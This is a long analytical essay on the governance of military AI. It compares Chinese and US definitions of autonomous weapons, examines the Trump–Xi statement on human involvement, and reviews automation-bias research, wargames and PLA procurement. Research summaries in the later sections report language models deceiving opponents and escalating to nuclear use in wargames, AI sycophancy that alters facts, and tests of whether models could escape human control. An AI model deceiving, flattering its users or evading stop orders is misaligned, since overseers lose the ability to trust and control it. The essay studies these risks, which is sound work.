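The attack on the allied crew is an "unintended engagement", the department's term for the use of force against people the commander did not mean to target. One such attack does not prove that anyone violated the directive, because the department promises only to reduce such attacks to acceptable levels. The commander exercised judgment before launch, based on facts that were true at the time. Whether that judgment was enough depends on how likely allies were to enter the area within two hours, and the directive sets no numerical limit on that risk. The commander could have relied on the information much more safely with a twenty-minute limit than with a two-hour one.

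China's criteria lead to a stranger result, in which the drone is neither banned nor acceptable. Nobody can stop it any longer, unless the two-hour timer counts as a way of ending its mission. To count as fully autonomous, it must lack human control during the "entire process". An operator supervised it for the first forty minutes, so on a strict reading it doesn't qualify, though it would have if the enemy had jammed the link from take-off. Even then, it would have at most three of the five features, because it attacks only radars and does not learn, so China's ban would not apply. But it isn't acceptable either, because that would require people to be able to suspend it at any time.

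A designer could satisfy both governments by making the drone fly home when it loses its data link, but the enemy could then protect every radar in the area with one good jammer. Semi-autonomous weapons partly solve this problem. Just Security cites early versions of the American Switchblade 600, whose guidance could keep pursuing a target after the drone lost its data link. Jamming at that point would not remove the human choice, because an operator had already picked the target. This approach doesn't help against radars that stay off until the drone is overhead.

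It can also be hard to establish afterwards whether a person or the weapon selected a target. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack supply convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

Suppose the commander sends a swarm of forty of these drones, which share what they detect and jointly select which one will attack. Under the directive, the swarm is autonomous for the same reason as the single drone. Testing matters more for the swarm, since forty drones following simple rules can produce behaviour not seen in a single drone. The recall link would be less useful, because one operator could call back the whole swarm but could hardly consider each attack separately. The directive doesn't limit how many drones one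 person may supervise.

A swarm sent after a particular group is harder to classify. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The operator selected that formation, so the attack began as semi-autonomous. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, they seem to be selecting targets themselves, and the directive doesn't make clear when the attack stops being semi-autonomous.

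China's criteria don't specify whether the weapon is the swarm or each drone in it. If a stop command reaches only thirty of the forty drones, people can terminate most of the swarm but have no way to stop the other ten. Sharing targets under fixed rules probably doesn't count as evolution, but learning an unfamiliar radar's signal during the flight and attacking that radar might. China acknowledged in 2022 that the criteria for autonomy and evolution needed to be more specific.

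Both definitions are also hard to apply to software on the ground that chooses targets and assigns a drone to each. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets, but that officials still think of the drone as the weapon. The paper recommends that the new directive cover the software explicitly. China would have to change its definition more, because it wants to limit the discussion to "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", and a program on a server carries no payload.

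| | China's papers to the CCW | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Weapons with all five features, if states agree a treaty | Developing or fielding a non-exempt autonomous weapon without senior approval or a waiver |
| Permits | Highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time and use lawfully | Autonomous weapons that pass review; semi-autonomous and some defensive weapons without senior review |
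| Leaves open | Weapons that people cannot always stop but that lack another of the five features; whether a timer counts as a way to stop | How much judgment is "appropriate"; how long before an attack a person may exercise it; when a scattered group is no longer a "specific target group" |

### The charge that each government protected its own weapons

Critics say China and the United States each defined autonomous weapons in a way that let them keep the weapons they wanted. Lawfare found that China's 2018 paper defined them "very narrowly, with many exclusions", and *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an article on a discussion site, calls the definition somewhat narrow. This definition and China's support for banning only the use of such weapons let it side with the countries demanding a treaty while it continued to develop nearly everything the treaty was supposed to stop.

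The United States can be criticized on similar grounds. In 2018 it joined Russia, Israel, Britain and France in rejecting talks on new international law, according to Stop Killer Robots. Its preferred rule depends on the word "appropriate", and officials in the department seeking the weapons decide what is appropriate.

China replied in the 2022 paper that a broader definition would bring in more disagreements and make any result less likely, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and even hinder peaceful uses of the technology. It also pointed out that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns.

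It is hard to name a weapon that anyone would have to abandon under China's five criteria. Negotiating over the worst weapons first is sensible, and the blinding laser protocol is a fair precedent. But countries were developing blinding lasers when they agreed to that protocol, so they gave something up.

The United States replies that the right amount of human involvement varies. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, supports this from experience. As a platoon leader in the US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he wants a person to make the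 decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

His argument supports treating environments differently and setting a firm rule in one of them. The directive allows different treatment but sets no such rule, so in principle the same three officials could approve an autonomous weapon for street fighting.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new version because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They have good reason to want them, since unreliable weapons kill their own side, but less reason to worry about errors that kill only foreign civilians. Horowitz did think Congress could make a difference by writing into law that human decisions are central to the use of force.

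The directive has the greater effect of the two because it already applies to real programmes. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and exempted by waiver, without revealing how they work.

China could answer its critics by dropping indiscriminate killing and evolution from the features a weapon must have to be banned. The ban would then cover any lethal weapon that operates without human control and that nobody can stop. This would include the radar-hunting drone if the enemy jammed its link from take-off, unless the timer counted as a way to stop it. China already describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, so the change would make that description binding. It would also oblige the Chinese army, like the American one, to give up drones that keep hunting after they lose contact.

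## What human involvement in a military decision requires

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", Reuters reported on 20 November 2026. SI is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, so this would be a much wider promise if both governments stood by it. But so far it rests on Bessent's word, and people can be involved in a decision without having much influence over it.

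### Bessent's account and the written record

Later in the interview Bessent described the agreement a third way, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Of the three versions, the first covers any military decision, however small, but it assumes that software makes the decision and requires only that a person take some part. The second restricts what software may do alone, though only in major actions. The third applies to the launch, so a commander could start an operation and leave the rest to software. Reuters also mentioned "other safeguards" but gave no details.

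Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they were, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Euronews contrasted the two leaders' approaches to AI in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for better coordination to guard against AI's "safety risks" and for AI to remain under human control. Thorbecke's translation has "security risks", which would suit a military agreement better, but neither version mentions armed forces. No Chinese official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's claim by early December.

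The omission matters more because the two governments are careful about recording results. After the Washington summit in September, the Chinese side published a numbered list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which included even the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It also included talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about humans in military decisions. Both governments did publish the promise on nuclear weapons after Lima.

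Xi may have repeated his general sentence about human control, and the Americans may have taken it as a promise about war. Or the leaders may have discussed military decisions, and Beijing preferred not to publish that. The second explanation is credible because Beijing was also selective after the Lima meeting in 2024, when it included a point about military AI only in its less prominent account. But in that case China did publish the point. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American claim that China has not contradicted.

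Some news reports have made the agreement sound firmer than it is. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, ran under a summary saying that humans must stay "in the loop". Bessent used neither "in charge" nor "in the loop" in the remarks that Reuters quoted, and both phrases are stronger than his word, "involved". Udinmwen also pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Thorbecke thought it felt like "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries. That is fair if Bessent's words are read loosely, but on a strict reading they would require large changes in how both armed forces plan to fight.

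### Which military actions are "major"

A government could call an action major because of the weapons it uses, the number of people it may kill, the rank of the officer who must approve it or the risk that it starts a war. The test it chooses can determine whether a missile-defence battery's launch, a cyber operation or an attack on a list of 500 bombing targets counts as major.

An air-defence crew's routine decision to shoot down an incoming missile can become a major action if the crew has misidentified the target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard because its software had classified the aircraft as a missile. If the battery had been Chinese and the aircraft American, the mistake might have started a war. A less serious incident caused a crisis between the two countries in 2001, when a Chinese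 fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days.

So whether a decision is "major" can't depend only on what the operator expects to happen. A rule based on possible consequences would cover the battery at all times in the Taiwan Strait, because foreign aircraft might always be nearby.

A cyber operation might kill nobody and still do more damage than an air raid. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread by itself to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya did not use AI, but it met the third version of Bessent's rule because people launched it, even though they could not then choose which companies it would reach. If "major" meant an operation likely to cause many deaths, the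 agreement would not cover a program like this.

The target list raises the problem of how to count attacks. Attacking 500 places in one night is a major operation by any definition, but attacking one of them might not be. A government that wanted to avoid the rule could describe the night's attacks as 500 small actions, each chosen by software. To prevent this, the two governments would have to count all attacks in the same plan together.

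Rank may be the most practical test of whether a decision is "major", because every army already reserves some decisions for senior commanders. The agreement could forbid software from making any decision that would otherwise need, say, a general's approval. But the two armies reserve different decisions for each rank and keep many of these rules secret, and either could exempt a decision by delegating it to a captain. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which has American and Chinese contributors, approaches the problem through acceptable uses of AI in national security. The two governments could list acceptable uses more easily than they could agree on a general meaning of "major".

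### When a person is "involved" and a system is "autonomous"

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying low over the sea at three times the speed of sound. The missile covers about a kilometre a second, so it will arrive in about 25 seconds. Tracking it and getting an interceptor to it take most of that time, so an officer might have five seconds to approve the shot. Navies therefore give such defensive systems an automatic mode, in which an officer switches the system on in advance and can stop it from firing.

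The officer is involved by deciding that the system should run. That can be a real decision if the officer first checks that no airliners are due and limits the system to fast, low objects, but it is much weaker if the crew leaves the automatic mode on for the whole voyage. Bessent's "always" suggests that a person should take part in each decision, but a literal rule would leave ships undefended, and neither navy could have accepted it.

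An officer who approves the whole list of 500 targets in an hour has 7.2 seconds for each one, enough to read a name and glance at a photograph. Five officers sharing the work would have 36 seconds per target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking the list would take more than 83 hours of work, so finishing it in an hour would require 84 officers.

Israeli intelligence officers have reportedly done something close to this. In 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer would get through 500 names in less than three hours. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each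 target independently.

An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour is in the loop but has only 7.2 seconds for each one. If 5% of the targets are mistaken, the officer has little chance of telling which 25 they are.

The same officer could instead spend the hour checking 25 targets picked at random, with 2.4 minutes for each. Assuming the officer recognised any mistake on seeing it, there would be a 73% chance of finding at least one of the list's 25 errors and sending the whole list back. This would give the officer better control over the quality of the list, but the other 475 targets would go unchecked. A rule that a human must approve each strike would forbid this sampling but allow the officer to approve every target after 7.2 seconds.

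Both governments have defined "autonomous," but their definitions are far apart. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous even when someone is watching and can intervene, and American commanders may use such weapons once senior officials approve them. Taken literally, Bessent's statement meant that the United States would not use them in major actions. That would be a big change in policy, and it would be odd for a treasury secretary to announce it on television. More likely he meant that software should not start a war or a large attack by itself.

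Under China's definition, by contrast, a weapon is autonomous only if people have no control over it at any point in the task. If Chinese officials understood "autonomous" this way, the promise would barely affect them, because they could keep it by having one officer supervise the first minute of a cyber operation or a drone attack.

### Experiments on how people use automated advice

These definitions matter largely because people don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to events on their instruments. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59%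 of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also followed the computer's wrong recommendations when accurate instruments showed something else.

The first kind of mistake affects warning systems, since people who expect a warning stop looking for trouble when no alarm sounds. The second kind is more worrying for a target list, because the officer's job is to notice when a recommendation conflicts with other evidence. The study's participants were students, but the researchers and others later found similar errors among professional air crews.

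Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was and measured what each participant knew about AI.

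People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer too readily to it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a great deal. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in their own ability, and whether the adviser, human or machine, was described as highly competent.

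This finding matters for any promise of human involvement, because most officers who work with AI will be neither novices nor engineers. A two-day course could plausibly move them from mild distrust to too much trust. The study doesn't prove that it would, since Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Their participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. Soldiers may be more careful when lives depend on the answer, or may defer more to the system when a commander has told them it works.

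Adding a second person, as armed forces do for many dangerous tasks, may not reduce automation bias. In another flight experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the computer missed and to follow it when it was wrong. Warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice but no more likely to notice events the computer had missed.

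### Language models as crisis advisers

In those experiments the machine performed a narrow task, such as identifying whose aircraft had been detected. A language model can generate advice on what a commander should do next, and there may be no correct answer to check that advice against.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame in which 214 national security experts, working in teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then had language models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families play the same scenario. The models broadly agreed with the experts on the kinds of action to take, but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it for a decision directly or had it simulate a discussion among the players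 first.

The simulated players in those discussions agreed with one another in what the researchers called "farcical harmony", and telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who asked one model to play five advisers would probably have received the same opinion from all five. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the findings can't be assumed to hold for any particular current system. The method is still useful because researchers need the human teams' choices to tell whether the models' choices are unusual.

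Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model could announce one intention and privately choose a different action, and the models used this to deceive each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing.

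GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under time pressure, when it knew the game would end at a fixed turn. An army that tested the model only without a deadline might consider it a cautious adviser and then consult it in a crisis with a deadline.

These games can't show how likely a real government with an AI adviser would be to use nuclear weapons. The models faced no consequences, no human teams played the same games for comparison, and a model may treat a simulated crisis as a contest to win. Stronger models have since replaced all three and may behave differently. But the results undermine the assumption that models become more restrained as they become more capable. The models in Payne's games reasoned at length about their opponents' credibility and intentions, and a tired official could find such arguments harder to reject than the crude output of 2023 models.

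In both studies, models and people played separately, but the events in Shenzhen concern people and models working together. An experiment on that would give experts advice from a current model, make some of it subtly bad, and count how often they followed the bad advice. That count would be better evidence about human involvement than any game between two machines.

### What turns involvement into control

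The British Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado in 2003 and found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. The crew checked for the signal by which friendly aircraft identify themselves and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they couldn't easily check their information against anyone else's. Their training had taught them to trust the system and had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

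Everyone in that crew was involved. Nothing in Bessent's three sentences would have required the army to do anything differently.

More **time** might have saved the Tornado. The investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. How much time a person needs depends on what there is to check, so no fixed number of seconds suits every weapon. When there can't be enough time, as with the ship and the low-flying missile, people can decide earlier by limiting where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what kind of target. The officer then controls those limits, and narrower limits give better control.

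Having time to review a target helps little if the reviewer can see only the machine's output. An officer checking a target needs **independent information**, such as a recent photograph or a report that the targeting software did not produce. This is becoming harder to arrange. If one AI system proposes the target and another summarises the intelligence about it, both may have relied on the same mistaken intercept, even though they look like two sources to the officer. It would help if officers could see the original material and record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's finding about highly recommended advisers also suggests being careful about telling officers how accurate a system is on average, when they need to know how well it handles cases like the one they are reviewing.

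Training should include cases in which the system is wrong. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, a headquarters could plant 25 false targets among 500 and count how many its officers reject. If they rejected only two, their approval would be close to a formality.

The overall rejection rate would be a poor substitute for this test, because rejections can look like independent judgment even when they are random. If 25 of 500 targets are wrong and officers reject ten at random, they will catch an average of 0.5 of the 25 errors.

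An officer also needs **authority to refuse**, in practice as well as under the rules. Someone who spends ten minutes on each target will finish six in an hour, when the commander expects 500. If the army treats that officer as an obstacle, the next one will work faster. An officer should be no worse off for refusing a target than for approving it. That probably means someone other than the commander waiting for the targets has to judge the officer's work.

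Without these conditions, human involvement may serve mainly to give people someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The demand in China's white paper that people take "ultimate responsibility" for military AI is open to this abuse, because an officer can be held responsible even with only 7.2 seconds to consider each target.

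Finally, people must be able to **stop the system** after it starts. A drone needs a communications link that works under jamming, or a time limit if it has no link. Malicious software that has spread to thousands of computers needs a way to disable every copy, which the designers would have to build in from the start and protect from the enemy. An AI agent that plans and carries out several steps must also not work around an order to stop.

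Developers have begun to test whether AI systems could escape human control. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess its V4 Pro system for this risk. A Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading models that anyone can download, and found that precursors to loss of control were already present and measurable. Both armed forces could copy this kind of testing, but these were general-purpose models, so the results don't establish how a military version would behave once connected to weapons.

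The ability to stop an attack is useful only if someone has a reason to stop it while it is still under way. In an operation against 500 targets, the first reports of a mistake may arrive after the 200th strike. If the attack runs continuously, an officer would have to interrupt all of it because of one bad report. Dividing it into ten waves of 50, with a pause between waves to examine the results, would give the officer nine planned points at which to stop. The pauses would also give the enemy time to move, so commanders would resist them.

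### The argument that human involvement can do harm

Some of the worst mistakes in recent wars came from people who had time or good information and misused it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes to deal with the aircraft. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, but the official American inquiry found that the ship's system had recorded it climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. Software that acted on the recorded altitude would not have made that error, though it might have made others.

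In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American team followed a white car by drone for about eight hours before destroying it. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs. The team made this mistake despite having far more than 7.2 seconds. A program that listed innocent explanations for the driver's actions might have helped, and so might a person whose only job was to argue against the strike.

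Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Machines don't panic or want revenge, and they can hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Whether they would obey the laws better depends on engineers solving problems that are still hard, such as recognising surrender. But if a system did make fewer mistakes than people, requiring a person to approve its choices might lead to more civilian deaths.

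*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse, presumably because they could not tell when to overrule it.

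This is a serious challenge to anyone who supports human involvement because it reduces errors, but differences between the experiments and war make it weaker than it appears. The experiments measured performance on tasks where researchers knew the right answer and could score thousands of cases. An army rarely learns whether each person it killed was a lawful target, and an enemy who discovers how a system identifies targets will try to fool it, so a success rate from tests may not hold for even the first week of fighting. Software errors also tend to repeat because every copy of a program has the same flaw, whereas a hundred officers will make different mistakes.

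Another argument for human involvement doesn't depend on accuracy. Many people believe that a person should decide whether to kill another person, even if a person would make a few more errors than a machine. This argument applies much more strongly to the list of 500 people or buildings than to the missile-defence battery, which normally shoots at objects.

Automation may reduce harm most when it can prevent an attack but not start one. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that takes the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The software has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had blacked out and could not have approved its action. A conscious pilot can override it.

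Targeting software could work on the same principle. It might block a strike when children appear on the video, or when the coordinates match a hospital, and leave an officer to decide whether to go ahead. Such a program on the Vincennes would have alerted the crew that the aircraft was climbing. Bessent's wording allows this, since a person would still have to launch the operation. The software could also be wrong, and a false alarm might let a legitimate target escape or delay the defence of soldiers under fire. But commanders would discover those errors quickly and complain about them, which they seldom do when an error kills strangers.

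## What the Chinese and American armed forces are building

Software that can only block an attack would satisfy every promise of human control that Xi, Trump and their officials have made, but most of the military AI in the two countries' published plans and purchases is meant to help commanders find targets sooner and shorten the time between noticing something and attacking it. This leaves people less time for each decision.

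### Intelligentized warfare in Chinese military writing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this as the latest of three stages. The PLA first acquired modern machinery ("mechanization"), then connected its forces with networks and data ("informatization"), and now wants AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. It calls the kind of war it expects to fight with these systems "intelligentized warfare". Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that this concept became the dominant idea in Chinese doctrine with the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by China's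 National Defense University.

The PLA plans to win by paralysing an enemy's forces instead of destroying them piece by piece. It would strike the sensors, communication networks and command posts that the rest of the force depends on, and AI would help it find them. American ships near Taiwan, for example, might rely on one aircraft to relay their data. Software that compared satellite images, radio signals and flight paths could identify that aircraft while it was still within range, whereas human staff might take too long. Choosing targets is therefore one of the main tasks the PLA has in mind for AI.

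Chinese military writers nevertheless reserve the final decision for people. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The number stating that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects growth in coverage of AI, from 967 articles to 2,513, but the statement also became somewhat more common relative to that coverage, rising from about one for every 21 articles on AI to one for every 16.

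Lim identified these articles by keywords and did not classify them by hand, so the figures are approximate. The articles are good evidence of the official line, because nothing appears in the newspaper without approval, but they can't show whether officers believe it or would follow it in a war.

Writers in the PLA Daily give two reasons for keeping a person in charge. An article on New Year's Eve 2024, quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), argued that AI lacks self-awareness and "must remain a tool guided by human judgment". That argument gets weaker as AI improves, and some Chinese writers already expect machines to take on more of the decision in later phases. The other reason, which Lim found in a 2025 article, is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. This reason is more likely to last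 because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

Some senior officers now want to go further. According to an August 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote in the journal China Military Science that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. He might have meant routine decisions, such as where to point each sensor. If he meant decisions to attack, his proposal contradicts the position the PLA Daily has published for eight years.

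### Party control and distrust of officers

The PLA answers to the Communist Party. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) explains that in each unit a party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Software that chose its own targets would bypass both. The party also controls officers by promoting, investigating and jailing them, which it cannot do to software. Chinese leaders would therefore have reasons to keep decisions with people even if AI never hit the wrong target. This fits the white paper's wording, which says human control is meant to prevent "unauthorized" actions.

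But China's leaders don't trust many of their officers. For about a decade the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues believe the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for these weaknesses.

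Xi has also been removing his most experienced generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, one remains, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi doesn't fully trust his commanders' competence. This is plausible, but the PLA had committed to intelligentization years before these purges and would probably be buying AI without them.

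Suppose the captain of a Chinese frigate receives a recommendation to fire from a system that headquarters has approved. If the captain agrees and the system is wrong, the blame is easy to share, but refusing a correct recommendation may look like incompetence or disloyalty. The captain therefore has a strong incentive not to use the final authority that the PLA Daily describes. Deferring to the system for this reason would be a rational way to protect a career, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency to trust machines too much.

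In June 2026 the PLA Daily warned of a related danger, AI models that alter facts to suit their users, and called it a "severe threat", according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Such models would do the most harm when advising senior commanders, whose staff may already hesitate to contradict them.

Central control is also slow. Since 30 July 2026 the PLA Daily has published at least four articles in favour of giving frontline commanders more freedom, DroneXL reported. One said that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. It proposed widening a unit's authority automatically under sudden threat and narrowing it again afterwards. Two air force researchers, who wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower", praised Delta, a Ukrainian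 system through which small units share targeting data. A Ukrainian unit that already has the authority to attack can strike a target inside its assigned area without asking again.

People would still make the decisions, but more of those decisions would fall to junior officers, whom the party trusts least and who would have the least time and the smallest staffs to check the software's output. The paper keeps strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. American analysts doubt that the party will let junior officers make the decisions even in smaller operations.

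### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement records are the best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI. CSET researchers found only 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 records from PLA units and state-owned defence companies in 2020, or about one in 190.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is tiny beside a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth. State companies and military-linked research institutes made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. But almost three-quarters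 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

Requests for proposals, in which the PLA asks companies for bids, show more about what it wanted than the notices, which show who was paid. Probasco and colleagues identified over 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large share of them. They found requests for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, to combine satellite images with other data, and to help commanders plan a response to major events. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, especially American strengths such as submarines and satellites. A few were for assessing damage after an attack.

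People could remain in charge of nearly all of this, but one request is harder to reconcile with close human control. The PLA wanted a system that could direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers do not report whether the aircraft were to carry weapons. If they were, one officer could hardly consider each attack separately, as with any large swarm.

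These records exclude everything classified, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers couldn't tell whether any of the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. Readers can't check the original documents because they are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references.

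More recent records mention large language models by name. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen. Such requests are strong evidence of demand for these tools but weaker evidence of their use. Chinese military researchers have also used the output of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* went further, concluding that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models.

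In its annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, the Pentagon said Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024, DefenseScoop reported. That progress was in civilian technology, which the PLA still has to make reliable enough for use in a headquarters.

On 25 March 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a combat vehicle and commands it from a second vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a research institute of the state company CETC wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations of swarms to large-scale use. CETC is among the PLA's biggest AI suppliers, so it has an interest in making this claim. Neither the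 broadcast nor the article established who approves each drone's attack.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The United States publishes its intentions more directly than China does. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force. He also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI (Department of War, 2026).

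Hegseth created seven projects, each with a single leader and a demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". Three others cover simulation, deterrence and office work. The last, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.

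The memo is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

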